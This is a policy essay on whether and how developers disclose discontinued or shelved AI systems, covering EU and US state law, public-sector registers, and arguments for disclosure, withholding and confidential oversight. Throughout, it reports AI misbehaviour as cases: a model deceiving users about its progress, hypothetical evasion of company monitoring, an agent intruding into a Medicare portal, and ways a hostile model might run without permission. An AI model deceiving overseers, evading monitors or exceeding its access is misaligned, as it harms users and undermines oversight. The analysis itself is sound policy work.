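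The Act also requires providers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident involves harm, such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. According to the code, signatories need to keep records before anything goes wrong, because by the time they notice an incident, the relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or lost. This is especially likely with discontinued systems, because the team that built one may have broken up, as Amazon's did.

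Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish one document, a summary of its training content. Compliance has been incomplete even for models still on sale. A few days after enforcement began in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that researchers had found 39 summaries and believed 20 more were missing. The researchers often had trouble finding the summaries or working out which models they covered. Enforcement for some older models doesn't start until 2027, and a developer that retires one before then may never publish a summary for it.

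The rules for high-risk systems are more useful to someone who wants to know what happened to a discontinued system. They don't apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Once they apply, a provider must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after putting it on the market or into service. If the provider finds that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must investigate and tell the authorities what was wrong and what it did about it. It must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on EU data protection and AI law, explains that regulators can also obtain data sets and, in certain cases, source code. The regulators have a duty of confidentiality towards the provider.

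The EU AI Act requires providers to register most high-risk systems in a public database and give each system's status: on the market or in service, no longer on the market or in service, or recalled. The database has no field for why a system's status changed, so a hiring tool that its provider withdrew for bias could have the same status as one that stopped selling. The Act also doesn't set a date for removing old entries. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go in a section that the public can't read, so a visa applicant who suspected that a faulty tool had sorted her application couldn't check there.

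Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person who is significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask whoever used the system to explain its role in the decision. The article doesn't limit this right to systems still in use. But the Act requires users of a high-risk system to keep its automatic logs for only six months, unless other laws require longer. An applicant who heard about a fault a year later might find that the developer still had the technical file but that the record of her own case was gone.

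### Registers of public-sector systems

Several governments keep registers of the AI systems that their agencies use. These registers include many simpler tools that the laws on frontier models do not cover, and they can show when an agency has stopped using a system.

In the United States, federal agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. The inventory records the stage each use has reached, and agencies can mark a use as retired. Readers have to compare inventories from different years to follow a system over time. The published inventories leave out national security systems, and the Department of Defense doesn't have to list its individual uses.

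The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form in which public bodies describe algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about people or deal directly with the public. Central government departments must use it, with some exemptions. The form records a tool's phase, from early design to retirement, and a department can update the record and leave it online when it stops using the tool. The Dutch algorithm register similarly labels each algorithm as in development, in use or out of use, and lists discontinued ones alongside the rest.

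An old entry helps someone who was refused a benefit or a visa, because it confirms that the tool existed and shows which office to ask. But these registers cover only the systems that agencies entered. The Home Office had scrapped its visa tool before the UK standard appeared, and a pilot that ends early may never get an entry. Even when a system has an entry, a label such as "retired" doesn't explain why the agency stopped using it.

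According to the California Legislature, state law requires an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, including those an agency has only proposed to use, develop or buy. The inventory can therefore record a system before anyone decides to abandon it. In describing the law, the Legislature doesn't mention systems that agencies used in the past, so the inventory may be less helpful to people harmed by an old system.

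### A shelved model under each law

Suppose a large developer trains a frontier model at offices in California, New York and Illinois. Its staff use the model for three months. Then deception tests show that the model misleads users about whether it has finished its work, and the company shelves it. OpenAI described a similar case with GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose also that it is 2028 and all three states' laws are fully in force.

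The company doesn't have to produce a transparency report in any of the three states, because it never deployed the model. It must still send each state a summary of any assessment it made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Shelving the model doesn't cancel this duty, since the assessment still exists. If the company made no such assessment, it has nothing to send, but it may have broken its own safety framework, which must describe how it reviews risks before extensive internal use. Each state can fine a company for breaking its framework.

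The deception itself probably doesn't count as a critical safety incident, because the model misled its users in a test meant to reveal deception, and the laws exclude what happens in such tests. It would count if the model had hidden its actions from the company's monitoring software during ordinary work, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The company would then have 72 hours to report it in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. Many cases would fall between these two. For example, an employee who relies on a false progress report is both a user and part of the company, so lawyers could argue about whether the model had deceived the developer and whether it had subverted any controls.

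If the company planned to sell the model in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would meet the threshold for systemic risk. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one. The Commission might therefore know about the model before the company shelved it. The company would not have to prepare the documentation that accompanies a market release or publish a summary of the training content. If nobody had been harmed, it would have no serious incident to report either.

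So the company must send regulators the risk summary, if there is one, and perhaps the European notification. It doesn't have to tell the public that the model existed. Nobody outside the company has a right to know the model's test scores, how often it deceived people, why the company shelved it or what happened to the weights. The risk summary might cover some of this, but the laws don't require it to.

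The company could still make an announcement. If it claimed that the model had posed no catastrophic risk when its own assessment found one, it could face a fine in any of the three states. Saying that it had dropped the model to save money might be just as misleading, but it would be legally safer because it isn't clearly a statement about catastrophic risk.

An employee could also speak up. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A tester who knew only that the model gave false progress reports might not meet this standard. Neither act protects staff who tell a newspaper,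 and California legislators removed contractors from the protection before the bill passed, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

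## The case for telling the public

The case for telling the public comes mostly from writers who worry about AI companies' secrecy in general, especially about powerful models the companies haven't released yet. They rarely discuss discontinued models. Their arguments apply only partly to those models and often justify much less than full publication.

### People exposed to a risk

METR, an independent tester of advanced AI models, gave the fullest statement of the argument from risk in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025. METR objects to regulating AI models like cars or toys, which manufacturers test before sale because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful model can endanger people who never use it, and can do so before its release. Thieves might steal the weights, employees might misuse the model, or the model might pursue goals that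 nobody intended, even during training.

The argument is that anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk owes them an account of it. A developer that trains, stores or uses a powerful model exposes the public to such a risk even if it doesn't release the model, so it owes the public an account of its unreleased models too. METR writes that the public "deserves to know what measures the lab is taking to mitigate these risks". The danger before release is real, since the OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot in September 2026 was still in training.

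Switching a model off removes some of this danger, because employees can no longer misuse it and it can't act on goals of its own. But METR points out that someone could still steal the weights, which makes training a model harder to undo than releasing it or using it internally. So the argument still holds for a shelved model if the developer has kept the weights.

The argument that people should be told about risks they face is much weaker if the developer has deleted every copy of the system, because the danger may be over. The past risk still matters if some of the harm could still appear. For example, a developer that deletes a model in June can't always be sure that nobody copied it in May. The size of the risk matters too. A firm that drops a tool for summarising engineers' notifications hasn't exposed anyone to serious danger, so this argument gives it no reason to disclose anything.

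METR mainly wants companies to publish their policies on building larger models, disclosing dangerous capabilities and controlling risks from internal use. It doesn't ask them to publish everything. It compares a dangerous capability to an unknown software flaw, which a responsible finder doesn't announce straight away, and it accepts that keeping a model secret gives some protection against thieves. For a shelved model, the argument would at minimum require the developer to say that it holds a model with a certain kind of dangerous capability and to describe in general terms how it protects the weights, without having to name the model.

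An outside assessor could provide this information for a whole company at once. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company, rather than for each model, and to combine the results in public assessments of the industry. Assessors can examine models that the public can't use. Wiblin, in *Landmark new METR report*, describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how a hostile Claude could start running without permission. Such an assessment could count a shelved model among the company's risks without identifying it.

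### People judged by a withdrawn system

Some discontinued systems made decisions about people, or helped to make them. If a faulty hiring tool unfairly rejected a job applicant, she has a claim to a fresh decision, but she can't pursue it unless the employer tells her about the tool. The employer therefore owes her that information. Withdrawing the tool doesn't remove this obligation, because her application remains rejected.

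This claim is narrower than a general right to know. In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok criticises people who invoke such a right without showing that anyone has a duty to tell them. Bernard Williams, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, agrees that the claim is often bogus but thinks it is sound when a public body holds information about you. The same reasoning seems to apply to an employer or a bank that has used software to judge you, though it doesn't extend to someone who is merely curious about an abandoned prototype.

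For most systems, the argument supports private notice rather than publication. Suppose a city used a tool to rank applications for housing benefit from March to October, and the tool underrated people who had moved often. The city could write to everyone whose application the tool had ranked, giving the name of the tool and the dates, describing the fault and explaining how to ask for another decision. The applicants don't need the source code or the test scores, and the public doesn't need to know who the applicants are.

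However, letters won't reach everyone. The city may have deleted its records, and people who move often are hard to find. Predictive policing software affects whole neighbourhoods, so there may be no list of names. The organisation then has to publish a notice, as a manufacturer does when it recalls a product without knowing who bought it.

Publication also lets people compare their results. Fifty rejected applicants who find each other might be able to tell whether a hiring tool treated women worse than men, which one applicant couldn't do alone. A public notice also makes it harder for an organisation to leave people off its mailing list undetected.

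An organisation could remove much of the need for disclosure by redoing the decisions itself. If the city reviewed every application by hand and paid people what it owed them, fewer people would need to know about the tool. Those people might still want to claim for other losses, such as an eviction while they waited for the money. But studies of abandoned systems found that owners seldom go back over old decisions. The argument also doesn't apply to a model that its developer shelved before anyone used it to make decisions about people.

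### Time to prepare

METR uses image generators as an example of why the public needs early notice. Developers usually train these models to refuse some requests, and often add watermarks to the pictures. A version without those safeguards can make extremely realistic pictures of almost anything. People are easier to fool if they don't know such a model exists, because they have less reason to suspect a surprising photograph.

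People can prepare for a new capability only if they know about it, and developers know first. Developers should therefore tell the public when they find a new capability, without waiting for a release. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that "the public deserves disclosure closer in time to when the capabilities are noticed."

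Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He gives this estimate in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay about AI that matches the best people at every mental task. A company can also announce a model long before releasing it. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, from mid-2026, notes that Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February and had not released it to the public four months later.

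This argument still applies after a developer shelves a model. If one company has trained a model that can break into well-defended computer systems, others can probably do the same before long. The same company may also release a successor within months, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. The public may need notice even more than it does for a delayed model, because no launch will reveal what the shelved model could do. The argument does not extend to retired models, because customers have already used them and a description of their capabilities at retirement comes too late to help anyone prepare.

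The public doesn't need much technical detail. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball propose that a company tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. The company wouldn't have to explain how it achieved the capability, and it could remain anonymous if the federal government's AI Safety Institute made the announcement.

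Some people need more detail than this to act. A bank that hears about a model's hacking skills can speed up its software repairs but won't know which to do first. The programmers who maintain the vulnerable software need specifics, which the model's developer can give them privately. Transformer makes a similar point about biological weapons. If a company learns that its model can explain new ways to make them, biosecurity experts and government officials need to know immediately, but most other people couldn't do anything useful with the details.

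A very short notice may be easy to misread. Williams complained in the 1980s that most of the British press made truths meaningless by presenting them superficially and in fragments. Some coverage of GPT-6.1 Astra had the same fault. The danger of confusion, or even panic, is a reason to say how often the model succeeded and under what conditions, so that readers can tell a rare result from a routine one.

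To help people prepare, disclosure would need to include at least the type of task, a rough success rate, the test conditions and the date. Even this has drawbacks. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn about new capabilities sooner. He used to think that announcing AI milestones would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. He also expects foreign governments to find out through spying, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project even while the work was kept secret from Congress.

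### Power exercised in secret

Ball and Kokotajlo also worry that only the companies and a few senior officials will know about AI systems that could change the world, which they call "a power imbalance that is fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government". Outsiders can restrain people who hold power over them only if they know roughly what those people are doing. A company that secretly builds and uses a very capable model may hold such power, so it should disclose enough for others to restrain it.

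A discontinued model gives its owner little power over anyone if nobody is running it, but a company may stop a model's release and still use it internally, keeping for itself a capability it considers too dangerous for others. Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people would check whether such a model was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide which warnings to take seriously. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The argument for disclosure also applies to public bodies that used a system to make decisions and later withdrew it, because people usually hold officials to account after the event.

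Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret conduct in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Actions that affect other people's rights are wrong, he wrote, "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the rule that a person acts on, and it fails the test if announcing it would defeat its purpose.

Under Kant's publicity test, a rule is wrong if announcing it would defeat its purpose. A rule of staying silent about shelved models whenever the truth would embarrass the developer fails this test, because once the rule was announced, people would treat silence as a sign of trouble and press for answers. A rule of withholding the details of a model's attacks until someone has repaired the flaws they exploit passes, because the developer could announce it and still achieve its purpose.

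Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) identifies several limits of Kant's test. The test applies to rules, not individual facts. The police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia without ruining it, but that doesn't make the raid unjust, and they could announce a general rule that they keep the dates of raids secret. But Kant didn't say how general the rule should be, so a developer could replace its rule about embarrassment with one that lets it withhold information to protect its legitimate interests. It could safely announce that rule and stay silent about the same models.

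Passing the test doesn't prove that a rule is fair, either. A powerful enough organisation can announce an unjust rule and follow it anyway, because nobody can stop it. A dominant AI company might openly refuse to discuss any shelved model and lose very few customers. The philosopher David Luban suggests improving the test by treating a rule's failure as evidence of injustice only if people would have good moral reasons for the reaction that defeats it. Anger at a company for hiding a serious fault would count, but hostility based on a misunderstanding would not.

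The encyclopedia also discusses the Glomar response, in which a US agency refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists. A rule that permits this can be public, provided people can debate the grounds for using it and there are procedural checks. A developer could have a similar rule for shelved models, for example those with dangerous biological capabilities. Kant's test therefore supports a public rule about secrecy more clearly than it supports disclosing every model.

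Bok reaches a similar conclusion, although she is more sympathetic to secrecy. "While all deception requires secrecy, all secrecy is not meant to deceive," she says in Time's *The Public Life of Secrecy*. In *Bok*, Lee quotes her view that people need some control over secrets to protect their identity, plans, actions and property. But in a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1982), she warns that secret practices "tend to spread and invite abuse". According to Williams, she thinks there are many reasons to withhold particular information, but none to hide the general considerations that govern official or professional practice.

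A company has plans and property to protect, so part of Bok's defence of secrecy applies to it. Her examples also show how far a company can go to keep secrets. One chemical company shipped the wrong additives to animal feed cooperatives in Michigan, which ruined many people's health and killed large numbers of cattle. It then threatened to sack any employee who helped the investigators.

Another objection is that a right to know may itself allow for secrets. Advocates of open government, such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz, argue that citizens of a democracy have a basic right to know what their government is doing and why. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) replies that people disagree about what citizens need to know, so someone has to define exactly what the right covers, and in a democracy the legislature does this. When it decides what citizens may see, it also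 decides what the state may withhold, so the same principles support both openness and some secrecy.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks democracy rules out secrets, but it doesn't help a private developer much, because it concerns governments that act on behalf of citizens. No voter chose an AI company to decide what the public may know, so a company can't claim a legislature's authority for its own silence. But citizens can't assert against a company the rights they have against their government. If they want such a right, their representatives have to create it.

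At a minimum, this argument supports a published policy for discontinued systems. The policy would state what the company discloses, what kinds of information it withholds and why, and it would require the company to say when it still uses a discontinued model internally. Someone must also be able to check whether the company follows the policy, which is partly why METR, Ball and Kokotajlo all want stronger protection for whistleblowers.

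### A record without failures

In a hypothetical case, developers train 20 models, release 15 and shelve five. In tests, one of the released models and four of the shelved ones deceive the testers. If the public learns only about the released models, it will know of deception in one model out of 15, rather than five out of 20.

| | Models | Deceived testers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 15 | 1 | 7% |
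| Shelved | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| All | 20 | 5 | 25% |

Outsiders who see only the 15 released models find deception in one of them, or 7%. The rate across all 20 models is 25%. Every published result is accurate, but the lower rate reflects a selection effect. Deception is one of the reasons developers shelve a model, so the released models aren't a fair sample.

Supporters of disclosure argue that people judge how AI development is going from a public record that leaves out many failures, so they will judge it too favourably unless developers disclose those failures. Even developers that support transparency tend to tie it to release. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that system cards would give the public important information, but the rules it proposes would require a card only when a company deploys a new model or adds a major capability to an existing one. Databases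 of abandoned systems don't fill the gap, since they record few projects that ended early.

A customer who wants to know how often released models deceive people can use the 7% figure, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know how often current training methods produce deceptive models. She would conclude that the methods are fairly safe, when they produced five deceptive models and the developers' checks caught four. She also couldn't measure how well the checks worked, because she would see only the model that got past them.

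Trends can mislead in the same way. Suppose developers train another 20 models the next year, releasing ten and shelving ten. One released model and nine shelved ones deceive testers. The public rate rises only from 7% to 10%, while the overall rate doubles from 25% to 50%.

Outsiders also need to know roughly why developers shelved the five models to tell whether the missing results matter. If developers had shelved them purely to save money, those models would probably have deceived testers about as often as the others, and leaving them out would have made little difference.

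Correcting the record takes little information. Developers could publish the number of models they trained and shelved, their broad reasons for shelving them, and how many failed each standard test. They wouldn't have to name the models or describe their training, and an industry body could combine the figures so that readers couldn't identify the companies.

These counts would need strict rules. Developers train many experimental versions, and a company could lower its apparent failure rate by counting every harmless one as a separate model. It might also shelve a model before running all the tests, or run fewer tests if it had to publish the results. The rules would have to define in advance what counts as a separate model and require developers to report any tests they did not run.

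Counts also cover only what someone thought to measure. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this problem from inside METR's work on its 2026 report about the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to explain in advance why each fact it wanted to publish was relevant to that risk. It couldn't ask companies open questions, such as how they trained their models, and the companies could redact what they had shared. When METR could finally discuss the material more widely, other researchers raised considerations it had missed. A table of test failures could likewise correct the known rate of deception and still leave out a fault nobody had thought to test for.

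## The case for withholding

People give several reasons for withholding information about discontinued systems, each meant to protect a different group, such as the possible victims of an attack, the company's investors, or users whose conversations are in the logs. Each reason has to be judged separately, because a good reason for hiding a method of attack may not justify hiding that the model existed.

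### Dangerous information

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies the risks of spreading true information partly by what the information consists of. Three of his types fit discontinued models well.

A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details, such as Bostrom's example of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A capable reader may work out the rest, and proof that such a bomb works makes other people more likely to succeed in building one. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. An attacker has to search among many ways to do harm for a good one, so a public warning about the weakest target saves them time.

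Suppose a developer shelves a model because it can take over the control systems of water-treatment plants. The working attacks and the training method are data hazards, and the news that a model can do this is an idea hazard. Engineers may have known for years that these control systems are weak, but an announcement that names the systems is still an attention hazard.

Suppose a developer drops a model because it was too good at breaking into industrial equipment. The case for secrecy is strongest for the model's attacks, because criminals could use them the same day and hardly anyone else needs them. The attacks lose most of their value once plants have repaired the flaws, though with old equipment that could take years. The training method stays sensitive until other developers find their own. Neither is a reason to hide the model's existence or the reason it was dropped, since disclosing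 those facts gives no one instructions.

The idea hazard is harder to address, because merely revealing that a capability is possible can create the risk. The first developer to reach a capability has some reason to conceal it, but only until someone else demonstrates something similar. OpenAI has already released GPT-6.1 Terra, which meets OpenAI's critical level for cyber capability, so another company would reveal little by disclosing that it had shelved a comparable model. Even the first developer could announce that it had shelved a model without saying what the model could do.

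Secrecy can also attract the attention it is supposed to avoid. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing the same short notice for every model it shelves, so the notice for a dangerous model wouldn't stand out.

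Bostrom's paper lists ways in which information can do harm, but it doesn't estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. He doesn't conclude that secrecy should be the default, and he thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. A developer that wants to withhold information therefore has to show both that a hazard exists and that it is serious.

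### Rivals and races

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argues that sharing code and research would leave more AI developers close to the front, and that a leader with close rivals can't easily pause. If a safety mechanism took six months to build and test after the rest of the AI was finished, or made the AI much slower, the leader might have to choose between using the mechanism and keeping its lead. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards.

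News of a capability reveals much less than code does, and Bostrom describes its effect as mixed. It helps society prepare, but it may also speed up rivals. Once rivals know that a capability is within reach, they can invest in it with less fear of wasting money (the idea hazard). They also learn how far ahead or behind they are.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this second effect mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A high μ therefore means that capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus the team's safety level, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance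 of disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the second-best team can try to win by taking fewer precautions. The leader responds by lowering its own safety level until the second team no longer thinks the extra risk is worthwhile. That level is the leader's lead divided by *e*, capped at 1, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%.

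For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Bitter rivals, capability matters a lot (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | Milder rivals, capability matters little (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 82% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 73% |

Publishing capabilities raises the risk from 33% to 42% between the bitter rivals but lowers it from 82% to 73% between the milder ones. Supporters of secrecy can fairly cite this model, but even here secrecy doesn't always reduce the risk.

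It also assumes that the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later model of races between states, allows for luck. States cut corners to win if they discover that their capabilities are close, and compete less if they discover that they are far apart. Unless small leads usually decide the race, the second effect is larger, so publishing capabilities makes a disaster less likely.

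The argument from racing becomes more serious when governments join in. A government that hears that a foreign company can break into well-defended computer systems may see a military threat and spend heavily on its own developers, or take them over. Bostrom's 2017 paper suggests that openness about capabilities would make nationalisation more likely, because governments could see when to step in. If two governments raced each other, no regulator above them could enforce a pause. The Apollo programme, which Bostrom describes as a direct response to American embarrassment over the Soviet satellite Sputnik, is a partial precedent. But news that a foreign company had decided not to release a model would probably be less provocative than a satellite that a rival state had launched.

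In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, a moderately hostile state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If that is right, publishing a training method in such a race would be much more dangerous than publishing a general description of what an AI system could do, because the method would help the other state catch up.

The argument from racing applies to few discontinued systems. It covers a shelved model near the frontier, but only until rivals reach the same level, which may not take long. It doesn't cover a hiring tool, or a retired model that rivals have been testing for years. If Kokotajlo is right that rivals will race and spy regardless, secrecy would mainly keep the public uninformed.

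It is also unclear how rivals would react if they learned only that a leading company had shelved a model. They might slow down because they had no new product to match, or speed up because the leader had a setback. The reasons for shelving a model are often safer to share than its capabilities. Bostrom thinks developers should share information about the risks of advanced AI and ways of controlling it, provided this doesn't reveal too much else. Most of what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6.1 Astra was of this kind.

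### Trade secrets

Companies also keep information secret because it is worth money. Suppose a company spends $80 million training a model with a new scoring method, and the model learns to lie about its work. A competitor that reads a full explanation of the failure can avoid the method and save its own $80 million. Lawyers call this knowledge of what doesn't work *negative know-how*.

American trade secret law can protect knowledge of what does not work. The *Uniform Trade Secrets Act*, a model law that nearly every state has adopted in some form, protects information only if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. According to the act's official comment, this can include the results of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. The protection has no fixed term, so it can last until the information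 becomes generally known.

But the law restrains other people, not the owner. It gives the company a claim against anyone who acquires the secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, or who knowingly discloses or uses a secret obtained that way. A rival can still learn the same lesson from its own experiments. The company is free to publish its own secret, so a company that cites trade secrets as a reason for silence is usually choosing not to disclose.

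In the $80 million example, the company would need to protect the formula for the scores, the mix of training data and the settings it tried. It could still say in general terms what had gone wrong, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. Competitors would gain very little from knowing that the company shelved a model that lied. Customers might be put off, but that would damage the company's reputation, not give away its know-how.

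A less self-interested version of this argument is that a rule forcing companies to share their results might slow progress. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter hold that companies invest less in research if they can't keep the profits from it. Bostrom considers the overall effect of such a rule uncertain, because openness also spares researchers from duplicating one another's work. With failed models, duplication can be dangerous as well as wasteful, since five companies might each train a deceptive model to learn what the first could have told the others.

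Companies that defend trade secrets have a commercial interest in them, and so do their investors. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues against broad disclosure rules on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. He doesn't rely on trade secrets. He first argues that the rules would be expensive to follow, because companies face penalties for inaccurate or incomplete disclosures and so need lawyers and staff to check them. A large company may have thousands of lawyers and a start-up none, so in his view the rules would help large companies tighten their hold on the market.

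Perault's second argument is constitutional. American courts generally let the government compel a company to disclose commercial information only if it is purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to produce. He cites two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against California disclosure requirements, one on assessments of risks to children and the other on social media companies' moderation policies. In the first case, the court held that these limits apply even when a company reports only to the government. Perault would instead require companies to publish a short fact sheet at each release, but not for shelved models. The sheet might include the release date, the supported languages and some standard test results.

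Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in light regulation, though that doesn't make these arguments wrong. Perault gives no figures for the cost, and the cost argument is weak against rules that apply only to the largest developers, as most duties in the three American state laws do. The constitutional argument is stronger. "We stopped work on this model on 4 May" is a factual statement, while an explanation of why the model was dangerous may involve disputed judgements. A duty to disclose that a model existed would therefore probably be easier to defend in court than a duty to explain why the company dropped it.

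### Users and unrepaired flaws

An account of what a system did may expose people without their consent. A chatbot's logs can include users' illnesses, debts and marital problems. Removing names isn't always enough, because a woman who mentions a rare disease and the village where she teaches is easy to identify. Bostrom notes that developers who share data sets sometimes need to protect users' privacy, and the same concern applies to incident logs.

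The owners of vulnerable software also need protection. An immediate public account of how an OpenAI agent got into the Australian Medicare portal, for example, could have helped other intruders. But that risk doesn't excuse OpenAI's delay in telling the Australian authorities, since secrecy was supposed to protect them.

Private conversations may need to stay secret for as long as the users are alive, whereas details of a flaw need to be withheld only until the owner has repaired it. A deadline on that secrecy is sensible, because a slow owner could otherwise leave its customers exposed indefinitely without telling them.

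Neither concern usually justifies hiding the system. A developer can keep the conversations private and still report that a model encouraged 30 users to stop taking their medication. Rare exceptions could include a tool built for one small clinic, since naming it might reveal who the patients were.

### Misunderstanding

Another argument for withholding is that people without expertise will misread whatever the developer publishes. Suppose a company reports that a shelved model deceived testers in 12% of cases. An expert would ask whether the testers had designed those cases to provoke deception, but other readers may assume that the model lied in one conversation out of eight. Comparisons between companies can mislead too. A developer that runs 40 tests for deception will probably find more of it than one that runs four, so the more careful company will look worse to readers who count the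 reported faults.

Bostrom describes a similar risk, which he calls an *ideological hazard*, in which true information leads someone in a bad direction because it combines with false beliefs or incomplete knowledge. In his 2017 paper, he describes technocrats who worry that a wide public debate about advanced AI would produce "more heat than light", citing the European debate over genetically modified crops. Supporters of direct democracy answer that the issues are too important to leave to programmers, chief executives and government insiders, who may have narrow interests.

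The risk of being misread may also affect what staff are willing to write down. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve that found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings on interest rates discouraged members from voicing dissent and seemed to make the debate worse. An engineer who expects to see her doubts about a model in a newspaper might keep them to herself. This is a reason to keep internal discussions private, though a company can still publish the decision and the test results.

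People would probably misread some disclosures, but that doesn't justify much secrecy. Bostrom points out that when the danger lies in partial information, the best response may be to provide more. In the example above, the company could publish the test conditions next to the 12% figure. The company might reasonably take a few days to write a clear explanation, but waiting five years won't make readers better at interpreting the number. The argument that people will misread disclosures would also justify hiding the faults of models people use every day, which few of its supporters would accept.

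Withholding information doesn't guarantee that people will understand the matter correctly. If an employee tells a journalist about a discontinued model, the public gets a partial account anyway, and the company has to correct it afterwards. Public alarm could itself cause harm, but whether disclosure frightens people is an empirical question.

### Who decides what stays secret

The most serious objection to withholding is that secrecy may protect the party that chooses it, as it protected Amazon when the company kept quiet about its hiring tool. A developer in the same position today could call the information hazardous, and outsiders couldn't check that claim without seeing the information.

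The objection applies even if everyone is honest. Bostrom remarks that most groups will probably regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic and careful about safety, whether or not they are, and that this makes it easy to rationalise keeping others out. Executives who believe their company is the responsible one will also tend to believe that keeping its secrets serves the public interest.

Bostrom concedes that policies restricting information "have often served special interests". He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so they tend to see publication as a threat to national security. According to *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz also argued in his 1989 essay that the long-term harms of secrecy outweigh its benefits, even for a country competing with adversaries. By openness he meant public access to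 the information needed for public decisions. For a shelved model, that would require disclosing far less than its training method.

Defenders of withholding can reasonably reply that a self-interested company can still be right about a hazard. Instructions for attacking a water plant are dangerous whoever benefits from hiding them. Wrongly withholding a fact is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing an attack, because the developer can release the fact later but can't take the attack back. Bostrom similarly argues that if AI projects in general can go from closed to open more easily than the reverse, a project that starts out open gives up a valuable option.

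This answer works well for attacks and training methods, but less well for facts that people need by a certain date. A rejected applicant may have lost her chance to appeal by the time the company changes its mind. The answer also assumes that the company will reconsider, which it has little reason to do if it benefits from silence.

Defenders can address part of this difficulty by limiting the company's discretion. Besides publishing its policy on secrecy, a company could record its reasons when it makes each decision and set a date for reviewing that decision. Outsiders would still have to trust the company to apply the policy honestly. Bostrom suggests in a note to his 2017 paper that a trusted neutral party could monitor progress at different organisations. Such a party could also examine the withheld information and judge whether the hazard is real.

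## The case for telling an overseeing body first

Under the third position, an overseeing body gets all the facts in confidence, the public gets a summary, and the remaining details come out later or never. Supporters want to keep dangerous details from attackers without letting the developer alone decide which details are dangerous.

An overseeing body can check claims that the public can't. Suppose a developer says that it shelved a model to save money and that the test results are too sensitive to publish. A regulator who reads the results can see whether the model also deceived its testers and whether publishing the results would help an attacker. If the results are merely embarrassing, the regulator can tell the developer to publish them.

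The obvious objection is that people now have to trust two organisations instead of one. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks what 13 organisations publish about their models' effects, notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. It argues that private disclosure can't produce trust and accountability by itself. Supporters of the middle position can accept this because they also want a public summary, but that summary has to contain enough to show whether the overseer is doing its job.

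### A framework for models used inside companies

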